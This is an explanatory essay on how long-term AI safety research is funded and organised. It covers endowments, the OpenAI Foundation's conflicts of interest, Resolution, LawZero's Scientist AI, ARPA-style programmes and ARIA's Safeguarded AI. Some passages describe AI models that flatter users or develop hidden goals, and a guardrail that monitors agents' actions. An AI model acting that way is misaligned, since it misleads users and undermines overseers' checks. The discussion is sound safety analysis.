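The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, much of it to reduce risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November its whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its grants. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy the next day, less than two weeks after the first press report that cast doubt on his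 companies' finances.

Some grantees lost their future income, and the FTX bankruptcy estate also asked them to return money they had already received. The charity Effective Ventures agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A notice period would not have helped, because the donor had never set the money aside. A funder can protect its grantees from its own failure by paying several years in advance or putting the full amount in a separate trust, but neither helps if a court decides the money belonged to somebody else.

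A programme should have several funders. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruists, a movement of donors who try to do the most good per dollar, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one donor. AI safety groups may find this hard, because so much of the new money comes from one industry. Anthropic has floated on the stock market at a record $1.5 trillion and plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Nobody knows how much of this will go to safety research and how much to poverty or animal welfare.

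Coefficient Giving is also linked to Anthropic through Dustin Moskovitz, who funds it with his wife Cari Tuna and was an early investor in the company. Last year the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. A programme with grants from Coefficient Giving, Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation would have three funders, but a crash in AI shares could hurt all three at once.

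### Company money

A company can stop funding a research programme whenever its executives change their plans. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned.

One remedy is to let an outsider choose who gets the money. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to help mathematicians cope with AI, and the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics and science, will manage and award the funding, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The companies therefore can't reward friendly mathematicians, but they still decide whether to fund a second round, and they had a say in what the money is for. OpenAI wants its share to help people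 examine and build on AI results, including its own.

Meta gave up more control when it created the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions to remove or keep posts. It put $280 million that it cannot take back into a trust, and the trustees choose the board's members. Wallsten considers this the best existing model of independent funding. But a company can give up control of the money and still limit what the recipients review. Wallsten also sees the board as a warning, because it spends its time on individual posts, which may not be the most important thing to review about a social network.

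He is harsher about the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded in 2016 and have largely paid for. He calls it "a very well-funded conversation" that produces consensus guidance. That is his opinion, and the partnership's database of AI incidents is useful to outsiders. But an organisation that needs all its members to keep paying has a reason to avoid findings that would offend any of them.

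### What an endowment costs

An endowment removes the funder's leverage, but it is expensive. At a payout rate of 4%, Wallsten's $12 million-a-year institute would need the $300 million mentioned earlier. Wallsten suggests $250 million and a rate of about 5%, which yields $12.5 million a year but leaves less protection against inflation and bad markets. If Resolution endowed its whole $160 million at 4%, it would have only $6.4 million a year, enough for 16 researchers at a full cost of $400,000 each and nothing else.

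A trust that spends its capital as well as its returns can pay out much more. If the capital earns 4% a year after inflation, $160 million gives these yearly budgets:

| How long the money has to last | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $36 million |
| 10 years | $20 million |
| 20 years | $12 million |
| For ever | $6.4 million |

While it lasts, a ten-year trust protects researchers from the donor just as well as a permanent endowment does, and for Wallsten's institute it would cost about $97 million instead of $300 million. It also makes more sense for a problem with a deadline. If dangerous AI arrived after ten years, a permanent endowment of $160 million would have provided $64 million to prepare for it, and the original $160 million would still be unspent.

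Donors seldom endow work that needs a lot of compute. Every $1 million of yearly computing takes $25 million of capital at 4%, and the bill is likely to grow. If the capital earns *r* a year after inflation and the budget has to grow by *g*, the formula is

capital = first year's budget ÷ (*r* − *g*).

With *r* at 4%, a $12 million budget needs an endowment of $300 million if it stays flat and $600 million if it grows by 2% a year. If it grows by 4% or more, no endowment is big enough. Groups that have to study the newest and largest models probably have this problem, but groups that repeat experiments of the same size don't, because a given amount of computing gets cheaper.

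OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). An endowment paying out 4% a year would need about $1.1 trillion to cover this shortfall. Investors valued the whole company at $1.25 trillion in November (Interfax-Ukraine, *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*).

### Wallsten's institute

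The institute Wallsten proposed in March 2026 is a good candidate for an endowment because its scholars would need very little computing. His illustrative budget is $11.6 million a year, including $300,000 for cloud computing and data. He argues that the institute could do without access to companies' models because it would study what companies and states will do. He points out that the strategists at RAND did not need enriched uranium to work out the theory of deterrence.

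Wallsten's main precedent is RAND, which became an independent nonprofit in 1948, when nuclear weapons were new and American officials had no settled way of thinking about them. Researchers at RAND and in its circle later developed ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. Wallsten credits these ideas with making the arms control treaties of the 1960s possible, although he admits that nobody can know whether they would have emerged without RAND. The institute he proposes would start by developing a shared vocabulary for AI governance.

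He acknowledges that RAND's analysts assumed people would behave rationally, which contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam, and that they had great influence without democratic oversight. Later, dependence on federal money and staff who moved between RAND and government weakened its independence. Its theories suited a contest between two superpowers, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies.

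Wallsten would model the way of working on the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where scholars choose their own problems and have no teaching duties. His institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, with no programme directors above them. Another 20 to 30 visitors a year would stay for three to six months, so professors could contribute without giving up tenure. An editor would work with the scholars on the research papers themselves, because Wallsten thinks the simplified summaries that think tanks produce usually lose important caveats. The campus would be well away from Washington and Brussels.

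Their work would include a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety policies constrain them, mathematical models of AI competition, and investigations after governance failures. They would also ask when competition makes AI safer and when regulation makes things worse. Wallsten says a finding against regulation would count as a success.

#### The money and the board

The institute would have its own board and would not belong to a government or university. Donors would get no seats on the board, no veto and no right to take money back. Trustees' terms would end at different times, so nobody could replace the whole board at once. The rules on conflicts of interest would be public.

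Wallsten proposes asking two or three frontier developers and one or two big foundations for the founding money. A small group would start with $3–5 million in the first year and raise the endowment over the first two years, using its early research to convince donors. This is the weakest part of the design, because for those two years the institute would have to impress the companies it studied while choosing its first scholars and questions. Wallsten himself cites research showing that founders have the most influence over an institution when they create it. It would be safer for the companies to put the money in a trust before the institute hired anyone, even if the trust released it in stages.

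It may also be hard to raise the capital. The Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems that Wallsten treats as his closest structural precedent, has kept its independence since 1984. Its founders hoped for a $300 million endowment, but forty years later it operates on $9–11 million a year and often runs a deficit. Perhaps for this reason, Wallsten leaves endowment income out of his detailed budget and suggests a mix of foundation support, government grants and membership fees. That is sensible, but it would give some funders back the leverage that the endowment was supposed to remove.

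#### How it would close

Wallsten thinks the institute's supporters should redesign it or give up if, after five years, its research has not clearly informed a single policy, regulation or company decision. Reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival, or in getting the next review contract, would judge whether it had.

Planning for closure matters more with an endowment than with a grant, because trustees who already have the money have little reason to close the programme. The founding documents should therefore specify who can order the closure and which charity would receive the remaining capital. The test itself is flawed, because a programme could pass it if a single friendly official cited one paper, yet fail it with a sound theory that might influence no one for ten years.

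#### His objections to his own plan

Wallsten gives several reasons why the plan might be a mistake. Regulation of AI development could entrench the biggest companies, or prove impossible without control over computing in general. Governments might do better to adapt institutions they already know, such as aviation regulators, or to rely on many small bodies that recognise each other's work. He replies that someone still has to find out when each objection holds, and that several bodies can coordinate only if they share concepts and evidence. This seems right, but it also supports giving more money to existing research groups.

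He also worries that a programme could fail from inside, with clever people doing clever work on questions that don't matter. RAND's nuclear strategists had a clear aim, to make catastrophic war less likely, but AI governance has no aim as definite. A study of six interdisciplinary university centres found that most were loose collections of individuals, despite enthusiasm and adequate money.

His hardest objection is that there may be no well-defined problem to solve. A handful of states controlled a small number of nuclear weapons, whereas AI has millions of users and a huge range of possible effects, so governments may have to handle it piecemeal, as they did the internet. Wallsten answers that $12 million a year is cheap compared with discovering in ten years that the world needed these ideas and didn't have them. But one could say that of almost any small institute with an important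 subject, and the fourteen people working on this problem are unlikely to conclude that it doesn't exist, because their salaries depend on it. An outside review after five years would answer the objection better than the low cost does.

The design would also need changes for alignment research, which requires experiments, but the legal structure carries over. Any donor could fund an alignment group through an irrevocable trust that has an independent board and spends its money over ten years.

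### Oxford's institute and OpenAI's nonprofit

Wallsten insists on a separate board largely because of what happened to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and it became one of the most influential centres for research on AI risk. In 2018 it won funding of up to £13.3 million, some of which depended on hiring. The Faculty of Philosophy, which hosted the institute, froze the institute's fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. The university closed the institute in April 2024.

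Those dates are documented, but people disagree about the reasons. The institute blamed administrative friction, while other accounts also mention controversies about its director, Nick Bostrom. Wallsten thinks a structure built for managing academic staff and degrees didn't suit a well-funded interdisciplinary centre with a higher profile than its department. The timing partly supports him, because the best-known controversy, over an offensive email Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, started in January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began. The controversy may still have made the institute harder to save. Either way, outside money didn't protect it, because the faculty controlled hiring.

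OpenAI had the opposite problem, since its nonprofit board had legal control but not enough money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and raised about $130 million in donations. In 2019, expecting to need billions for compute, it created a subsidiary that could sell shares to investors and pay them a limited profit. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that the nonprofit's own spending dropped from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. It dropped mainly because the research had moved to the subsidiary.

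In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the biggest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run a company that its employees and investors were ready to abandon.

In October 2025, after long negotiations with state regulators, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that makes profits for shareholders but must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept formal control. People disagree about whether it has lost its independence. Its board can still overrule the company on safety and security. But because donations could not pay for frontier training, an organisation that began with no need to earn a return for anyone now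 oversees a business that needs new investors nearly every year.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The $130 billion quoted earlier for the foundation's stake dates from the restructuring. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) put the stake at $180 billion by March 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation valued its shares, warrants (rights to acquire more shares) and other assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, in a tax filing that The New York Times obtained in December. That makes the foundation the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

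Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, so a 26% stake would have risen from about $222 billion to $325 billion. The foundation's actual gain was probably smaller, because issuing new shares usually reduces existing shareholders' percentages.

The OpenAI Foundation gave away very little at first. In 2024 it made $7.6 million in grants, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning very powerful AI, according to Observer. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its $167 billion in assets. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) explains that American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would have been more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't bind the OpenAI Foundation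 because it still counts as a public charity under tax law, according to Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The foundation also has a practical excuse, since shares in a private company are hard to sell.

In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved that much in about eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The $1 billion is a large increase, but only 0.6% of its assets. It has set no date for the $25 billion it pledged in 2025, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

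At least $285 million of the 2026 money is for purposes other than AI safety:

- In April the foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences, as Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, recalls.
- It is supporting more than $125 million in grants for public health data, according to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*.
- Community and other nonprofits received $9.5 million in the spring and another $50 million in October, the latter described in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

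It is much less clear what alignment researchers will get.

Recipients of the community grants can spend the $50 million as they see fit and don't have to use OpenAI's products. Vox reports that several of the earlier recipients belonged to a coalition that had campaigned against the company's restructuring. This might mean the foundation tolerates critics, or hopes to soften them. A better test of its tolerance would be an unrestricted grant to researchers whose results could delay one of OpenAI's products.

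#### The conflict of interest

If the foundation's safety committee chose a delay that lowered the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $17 billion on paper, based on the December figures. That is 17 times what it planned to give away in the year. Its directors might believe the money would do enormous good, which could worsen the conflict of interest, because they could tell themselves that releasing the model was the charitable choice.

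Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told Vox that the foundation is "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company." That is too strong if it includes decisions that hurt the company only slightly, since OpenAI did pause its most advanced training in the autumn. But a short pause after an incident is little evidence of what the foundation would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted.

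Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was appointed to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September, which is somewhat encouraging. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, his presence on the board shouldn't reassure anyone much until the committee does something outsiders can see.

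OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). A listing would make the foundation's shares easier to sell. The foundation's control rests on special voting rights, so it could sell much of its stake, buy ordinary investments and still appoint the company's directors. It would then have less to lose from a safety decision and could pay for long-term research even if OpenAI failed. But a listed company has many more shareholders who object when its share price falls.

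### Mission hedging

One argument for keeping the shares comes from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, who pointed out in 2017 that a charity might do more good by investing in the companies it objects to. If those companies prosper, the problem they contribute to gets worse, but the charity has more money to fight it when the money is most useful. Supporters call this strategy mission hedging. An AI safety fund that followed it would hold shares in AI developers or chip makers.

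Suppose a fund has $100 million and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares double if progress is fast and lose half their value if it is slow. Ordinary shares gain 25% either way, so both investments have the same average return. The better choice depends on how much good a dollar of safety spending does under fast progress compared with slow progress. Measured in millions of dollars of spending under slow progress, the results are:

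| Value of a safety dollar under fast progress | AI shares | Ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times its value under slow progress | 325 | 250 |
| The same | 125 | 125 |
| Half | 75 | 94 |

In the first row, the AI shares give (0.5 × 200 × 3) + (0.5 × 50) = 325, which is 30% more than ordinary shares for the same average return. The danger is greater when progress is fast, which favours the first row, but a dollar can do less good then because it may arrive too late for work that has to be done in sequence. Good projects may also run out before the money does, since Anthropic's founders, Coefficient Giving's donors and the OpenAI Foundation will all have more to give at the same time if AI shares soar. These donors already hold a great deal of AI stock, so a small safety fund might do more good by owning something else, which would let it keep researchers employed after a crash.

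The hedge can also fail when it is needed. A serious accident might show that AI is more dangerous than people thought and provoke strict regulation that makes AI shares collapse. The fund would then have little money just as governments became willing to listen to safety researchers.

Even if hedging is sound in general, it doesn't justify the OpenAI Foundation's position. The case for hedging applies to an investor who collects the gains but is too small to affect the danger. The foundation controls the company, so it can make the danger larger or smaller, and it loses money if it makes the company more cautious. A separate trust could own the same shares with no say over OpenAI, and be required to sell some as the price rose and spend the proceeds on safety research. That would be a hedge without a conflict of interest on the company's board, although the trust's grantees might still hesitate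 to publish findings that could lower the share price.

### Combining the sources

A programme can match each source of funding to the costs it suits. An endowment or ten-year trust is best for salaries, because a programme that loses its researchers can't easily get them back. Compute can come from yearly grants and contracts, because a large experiment is easier to postpone. If a programme spends $12 million a year on people and $8 million on compute, a ten-year trust for the people would cost about $97 million. A yearly funder who disliked the results could then stop some experiments but not close the programme.

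The remaining funders should be ones whose finances don't rise and fall together. A government, a foundation with ordinary investments and an AI company's charitable fund are safer than three donors with AI shares, even if those donors would give more. The programme should also plan how it would replace its largest funder. If one government paid for half the compute, a reserve of $8 million would cover its contribution for two years.

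Money from an interested party is safest when it comes as a single irrevocable payment and somebody else chooses the researchers. A programme that has to accept shorter grants from a company can at least publish the contracts, keep the right to publish unfavourable results, and refuse any clause that lets the company end the grant because of a finding. A programme that can't afford to lose the grant will find these rules hard to enforce.

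## How to organise the research

Research with secure funding is usually organised in one of three ways. A standing laboratory employs researchers for the long term. In a directed programme, one manager pays outside teams to reach a goal. A fund gives grants to outside researchers who propose their own projects.

| Form | Who chooses the problems | How teams interact | How work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
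| Standing laboratory | Research leaders, often with a lot of freedom for staff | Every day, in the same buildings | Leaders move people to something else |
| Directed programme | One manager, for a few years | Through the manager, at set meetings | The manager cuts a team, or the programme's term runs out |
| Outside grants | Applicants propose and reviewers select | Rarely, unless the funder arranges it | The grant runs out |

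### Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the standing laboratory people most often want to copy. Its researchers invented the transistor, and Claude Shannon worked out the mathematical theory of information there.

Theorists at Bell Labs worked close to experimentalists and engineers. In 1945 the physicist William Shockley designed a semiconductor amplifier that didn't work. John Bardeen, a theorist, suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were shielding the rest of the material from the electric field. Walter Brattain, an experimentalist, tested this, and the two men traded ideas and results until they had a working transistor in December 1947. Bell Labs engineers then spent several years turning it into a device that AT&T's factories could make. If Bardeen and Brattain had worked at different universities, each exchange might have taken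 months.

AT&T could afford this because it had a monopoly on most American telephone service. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit, and research counted as a cost, so customers paid for Bell Labs through their phone bills. No rival could undercut AT&T by doing less research. AT&T also owned the network and the factories, so it could make and use the useful inventions itself.

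Bell Labs could drop an approach without dismissing the people who worked on it, although it was sometimes slow to drop one. It spent decades developing hollow metal pipes to carry telephone calls as very short radio waves, and gave them up in the 1970s, when glass fibre turned out to be better. After an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984, the company had to compete for customers, and Bell Labs gradually shrank and took on shorter projects.

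The big AI developers are rich enough to pay for a Bell Labs, but their rivals would benefit from its research too. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Phone bills funded Bell Labs, and a government could imitate that by charging every developer the same levy, so that none fell behind the others by paying. A levy of 0.1% on the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 would raise up to $740 million, more than four times Resolution's whole grant. But it would need a new law, and developers in other countries wouldn't pay.

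### Resolution

Resolution is trying to build something similar for alignment on a far smaller scale. Its founders Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Their co-founders Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi come from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research there. Resolution will have its main office in Berkeley, California, and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch.

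The founders want better reasons to expect that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. One would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level if training time, data and similar quantities become large enough. Mathematicians have such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Even then, developers may not be able to work out from such a proof how much training is enough.

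One argument for a single organisation is that a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, a theorist may prove that a debate between two AIs has a safe equilibrium, in which neither gains by misleading the judge. The proof is useless if training never reaches that equilibrium, and Timaeus's work on how networks learn might show whether it does. Over three years, colleagues who talk every week would have about 150 chances to make such connections, while two organisations that meet every six months would have six.

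Resolution will still have fairly independent parts. A handful of research directors will choose their own directions, hire their own teams and report to Irving. This saves a lot of coordination. Sixty people form 1,770 possible pairs, whereas five teams of twelve have only 330 pairs inside the teams, plus ten between the directors. But the other 1,430 pairs join people from different areas, and a single organisation was supposed to make conversations between them possible. Resolution will have to arrange some of those conversations.

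Resolution's grant consists of a $108 million base and up to $52 million more, depending on hiring and compute needs. These conditions are reasonable for a laboratory too new to have findings, but they also give its founders a reason to hire quickly. At a full cost of $400,000 a person per year, 40 to 80 staff would cost $16–32 million a year, so the base would last roughly three to seven years if none of it went on compute. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results.

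Irving and his colleagues could have joined a frontier developer, which would have given them its models, its security and a close view of how it trains those models. They founded Resolution as an independent organisation instead, partly because they may find only obstacles to alignment, which would be easier to publicise from outside a developer. They also think that company safety teams have settled on too few approaches, nearly all experimental, because urgent work crowds out everything else. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both chosen to shorten their research horizons, which is some evidence for this. The founders accept that the same thing could happen at Resolution, and hope that a culture of backing several approaches will prevent it.

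These are all plans. The founders have good records, but they earned them elsewhere. Irving, for example, did early work on training models from human feedback, which is now the main alignment technique. Resolution also hasn't said how it would close a research area that wasn't working, which matters more when each area has a director with a team to protect.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero has raised a similar amount of money, but it concentrates on a single design called Scientist AI, which would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please their users, as companies do today, teaches them to choose answers for their consequences, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals.

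It would work in these steps:

1. Software labels the training data so that claims look different from facts. If a letter mentions an apple, the system records that "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666", not that Newton had an apple. It reserves the plain factual form for direct measurements, computations it has run, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth it has to work out.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach after seeing all the evidence.
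3. For a harder question, another component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might affect the answer, and the Predictor judges how likely each of them is.
4. The system averages its answer over a small sample of these possibilities.

The Newton example comes from LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, and the technical details from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

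The labels matter because people have reasons to say things that aren't true. Suppose half of all new diet pills are safe, and sellers describe 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones as safe. A model that treated a seller's claim of safety as a fact would assign a probability of 100% to the pill being safe. The correct probability is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.4), or about 54%, only slightly above the original 50%.

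The Explainer would be useful when the system acts as a guardrail, a filter that checks what another AI is about to do. If an agent is about to delete an old folder, the Explainer might suggest that the folder holds the only copy of some customer records. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that this is true, and a 90% chance that deletion would do serious harm if it is true and 2% if it isn't. The overall chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%, and the guardrail would block the deletion. A person could also read the reason, because the Explainer writes its suggestions in ordinary language.

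#### The case for its safety

The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that such a system would be safe because it has no lasting goals, is not aware of its own situation, and can only calculate probabilities. The paper also discusses how Scientist AI might become an agent, either because somebody modified it or because goal-directed behaviour emerged in training. The newer safety argument is meant to rule out the second possibility by showing that a Predictor close enough to the Bayesian ideal would be honest, and therefore safe to use.

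LawZero acknowledges that this argument rests on assumptions and deals only with the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or ordinary mistakes, and mistakes could be a big problem for a guardrail. Suppose one in 10,000 actions by an AI agent is harmful, and the guardrail correctly judges 99% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of its alarms would be false, so users might switch it off.

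It is also uncertain how much of Scientist AI LawZero will build. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a long-term plan to train the whole system from scratch, which would differ greatly from how companies build their best models. For now, LawZero is working on a guardrail for existing models. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero staff member Saine said that "maybe at the end" there would be a completely new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude.

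#### Its money and independence

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 after developing it inside Mila, the Québec AI institute he also founded. Its early donors included the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Nvidia. LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for researchers, computing and an office in Berlin. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero had started a campaign in February to grow to more than 200 staff.

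As a nonprofit with an independent board, LawZero has no shareholders who could demand a faster release. Its board and advisory council include Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and the former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven. But nonprofit status protects it much less from governments, two of which now provide most of its known funding and could withhold future money if they wanted a national product sooner.

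LawZero relies so heavily on one design that its funders should worry about repeating the mistakes of Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project. They could release the money in stages and test the design fairly cheaply by asking an outside team to compare the guardrail with a simpler monitor, such as an ordinary language model instructed to look for harmful actions. If Scientist AI did no better after several attempts, LawZero could keep its researchers and change the design.

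### The ARPA model

ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, has no laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers from universities and companies, usually for three to five years. A manager proposes a goal that looks barely possible, and the agency's leaders approve a budget. The manager then sets milestones and picks teams to work on different parts of the problem, often with several trying rival methods. If one team falls behind, the manager can end its contract and give the money to another.

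Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, attribute much of the ARPA model's character to managers' freedom to design programmes, choose projects and intervene in them. They think the model suits research with a practical mission, on an early-stage technology, in a field where the usual funders leave good ideas unsupported. Alignment fits this description reasonably well, because its methods are still immature and companies have too little reason to pay for safety methods that would benefit everybody.

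The fixed term affects managers as well as projects. A manager with four years has little time to build up personal power and a strong reason to stop projects that aren't working. IFP's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) stresses that whoever designs the research should also control the money. It cites former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who considers this a big part of the agency's success. A single manager can back an idea that half the experts think is foolish, while a committee that scores proposals tends to choose the ones nobody dislikes.

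DARPA can also stop work that succeeds. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to make computers understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's system, Harpy, met the target in 1976, but DARPA didn't fund a follow-up and resumed large-scale speech research only in the 1980s. Harpy drew on a statistical method that later dominated speech recognition for decades. A standing laboratory would probably have kept a few people working on it.

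Most of the evidence for the model comes from famous successes, such as the network that grew into the internet. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* adds early work on mRNA vaccines, which began with one manager's idea. These examples don't show how many managers spent just as much and achieved nothing. Governments have found the model hard to copy. The American agencies for energy and intelligence research are generally considered successful copies, but the version at the Department of Homeland Security never got the same independence.

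### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a temporary nonprofit set up to build one tool, dataset or method that is too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. It has its own chief executive and full-time staff, usually has a budget of tens of millions of dollars, and lasts about five years. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques helped develop the idea, and the nonprofit Convergent Research has started several since 2021.

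One such organisation maintains the proof language Lean. Lean needed years of engineering work, such as speeding up the software and improving the documentation, that would rarely earn a professor a publication. The language had existed for about a decade when the organisation started in 2023, so the team knew what it had to build.

A focused research organisation could also do other jobs for safety research, such as building large sets of models with deliberately planted faults, which many groups could use to test their methods. It is a poor choice for finding the right definition of an aligned AI, because nobody can write a five-year engineering plan for that. Its closing date is also a problem if the tool it builds succeeds, because somebody has to maintain the tool afterwards.

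### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of ARPA, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a programme director who wanted AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees. It will end in late 2027, so it is too short to count as long-horizon.

Dalrymple's original plan was for an AI to design, say, a controller for a power grid, together with a certificate that the controller would keep the grid within safe limits. A small trusted program, the gatekeeper, would check the certificate before anyone could use the controller. One type of certificate is a function *B* of the grid's condition that is

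- zero or less in every condition the grid might start in,
- above zero in every dangerous condition, and
- unable to increase while the grid is running.

If such a function exists, the grid can't reach a dangerous condition. Finding *B* may be extremely hard, so an AI would do it, but checking it is much easier. The guarantee depends on how accurately the mathematical model describes the grid. For example, if the model leaves out ice on the power lines, the proof doesn't rule out dangers caused by ice.

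Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The programme had separate parts for building the mathematical tools, training AI to use them, and trying them in industry. For the training part, ARIA (2025) invited bids for a single £18 million grant, which would have created a new organisation to run the whole research agenda. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams had already received funding to spend three and a half months on full proposals.

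Dalrymple cancelled the competition shortly before its deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling colleagues that he would probably reject every bid, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed that they should. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

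ARIA later dropped a second round of industrial projects too, but let the existing ones finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also attributes the change to governments becoming less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. Her May 2026 plan aims to make society more resilient by using AI agents to write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. About a decade earlier, a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, had shown that verified software could resist hackers.

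The change shows a strength of the ARPA model, which lets one manager redirect funding when he changes his mind. The Fifth Generation project couldn't have moved its hardware budget to neural networks that way two years into its ten-year plan. But up to five teams had together put as much as 17 months of work into a competition that nobody won, on top of whatever other bidders put in. Good teams may hesitate to bid next time unless ARIA compensates them when it cancels.

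The programme also moved some way from the original problem. Verified software would limit the damage from an AI that attacks computer networks, but it wouldn't change the AI's goals or stop a company from releasing it. Given what Dalrymple had learned, the move was probably still right. It came from asking whether frontier developers would soon build the same thing anyway, a question other funders could ask every year.

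ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains. The programme's larger aim of having fleets of AI agents verify critical systems at great speed is still a plan.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives researchers much more freedom to choose their own problems. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and had more than £27 million by February 2026. The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 for full proposals and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a statement by the British science ministry, DSIT.

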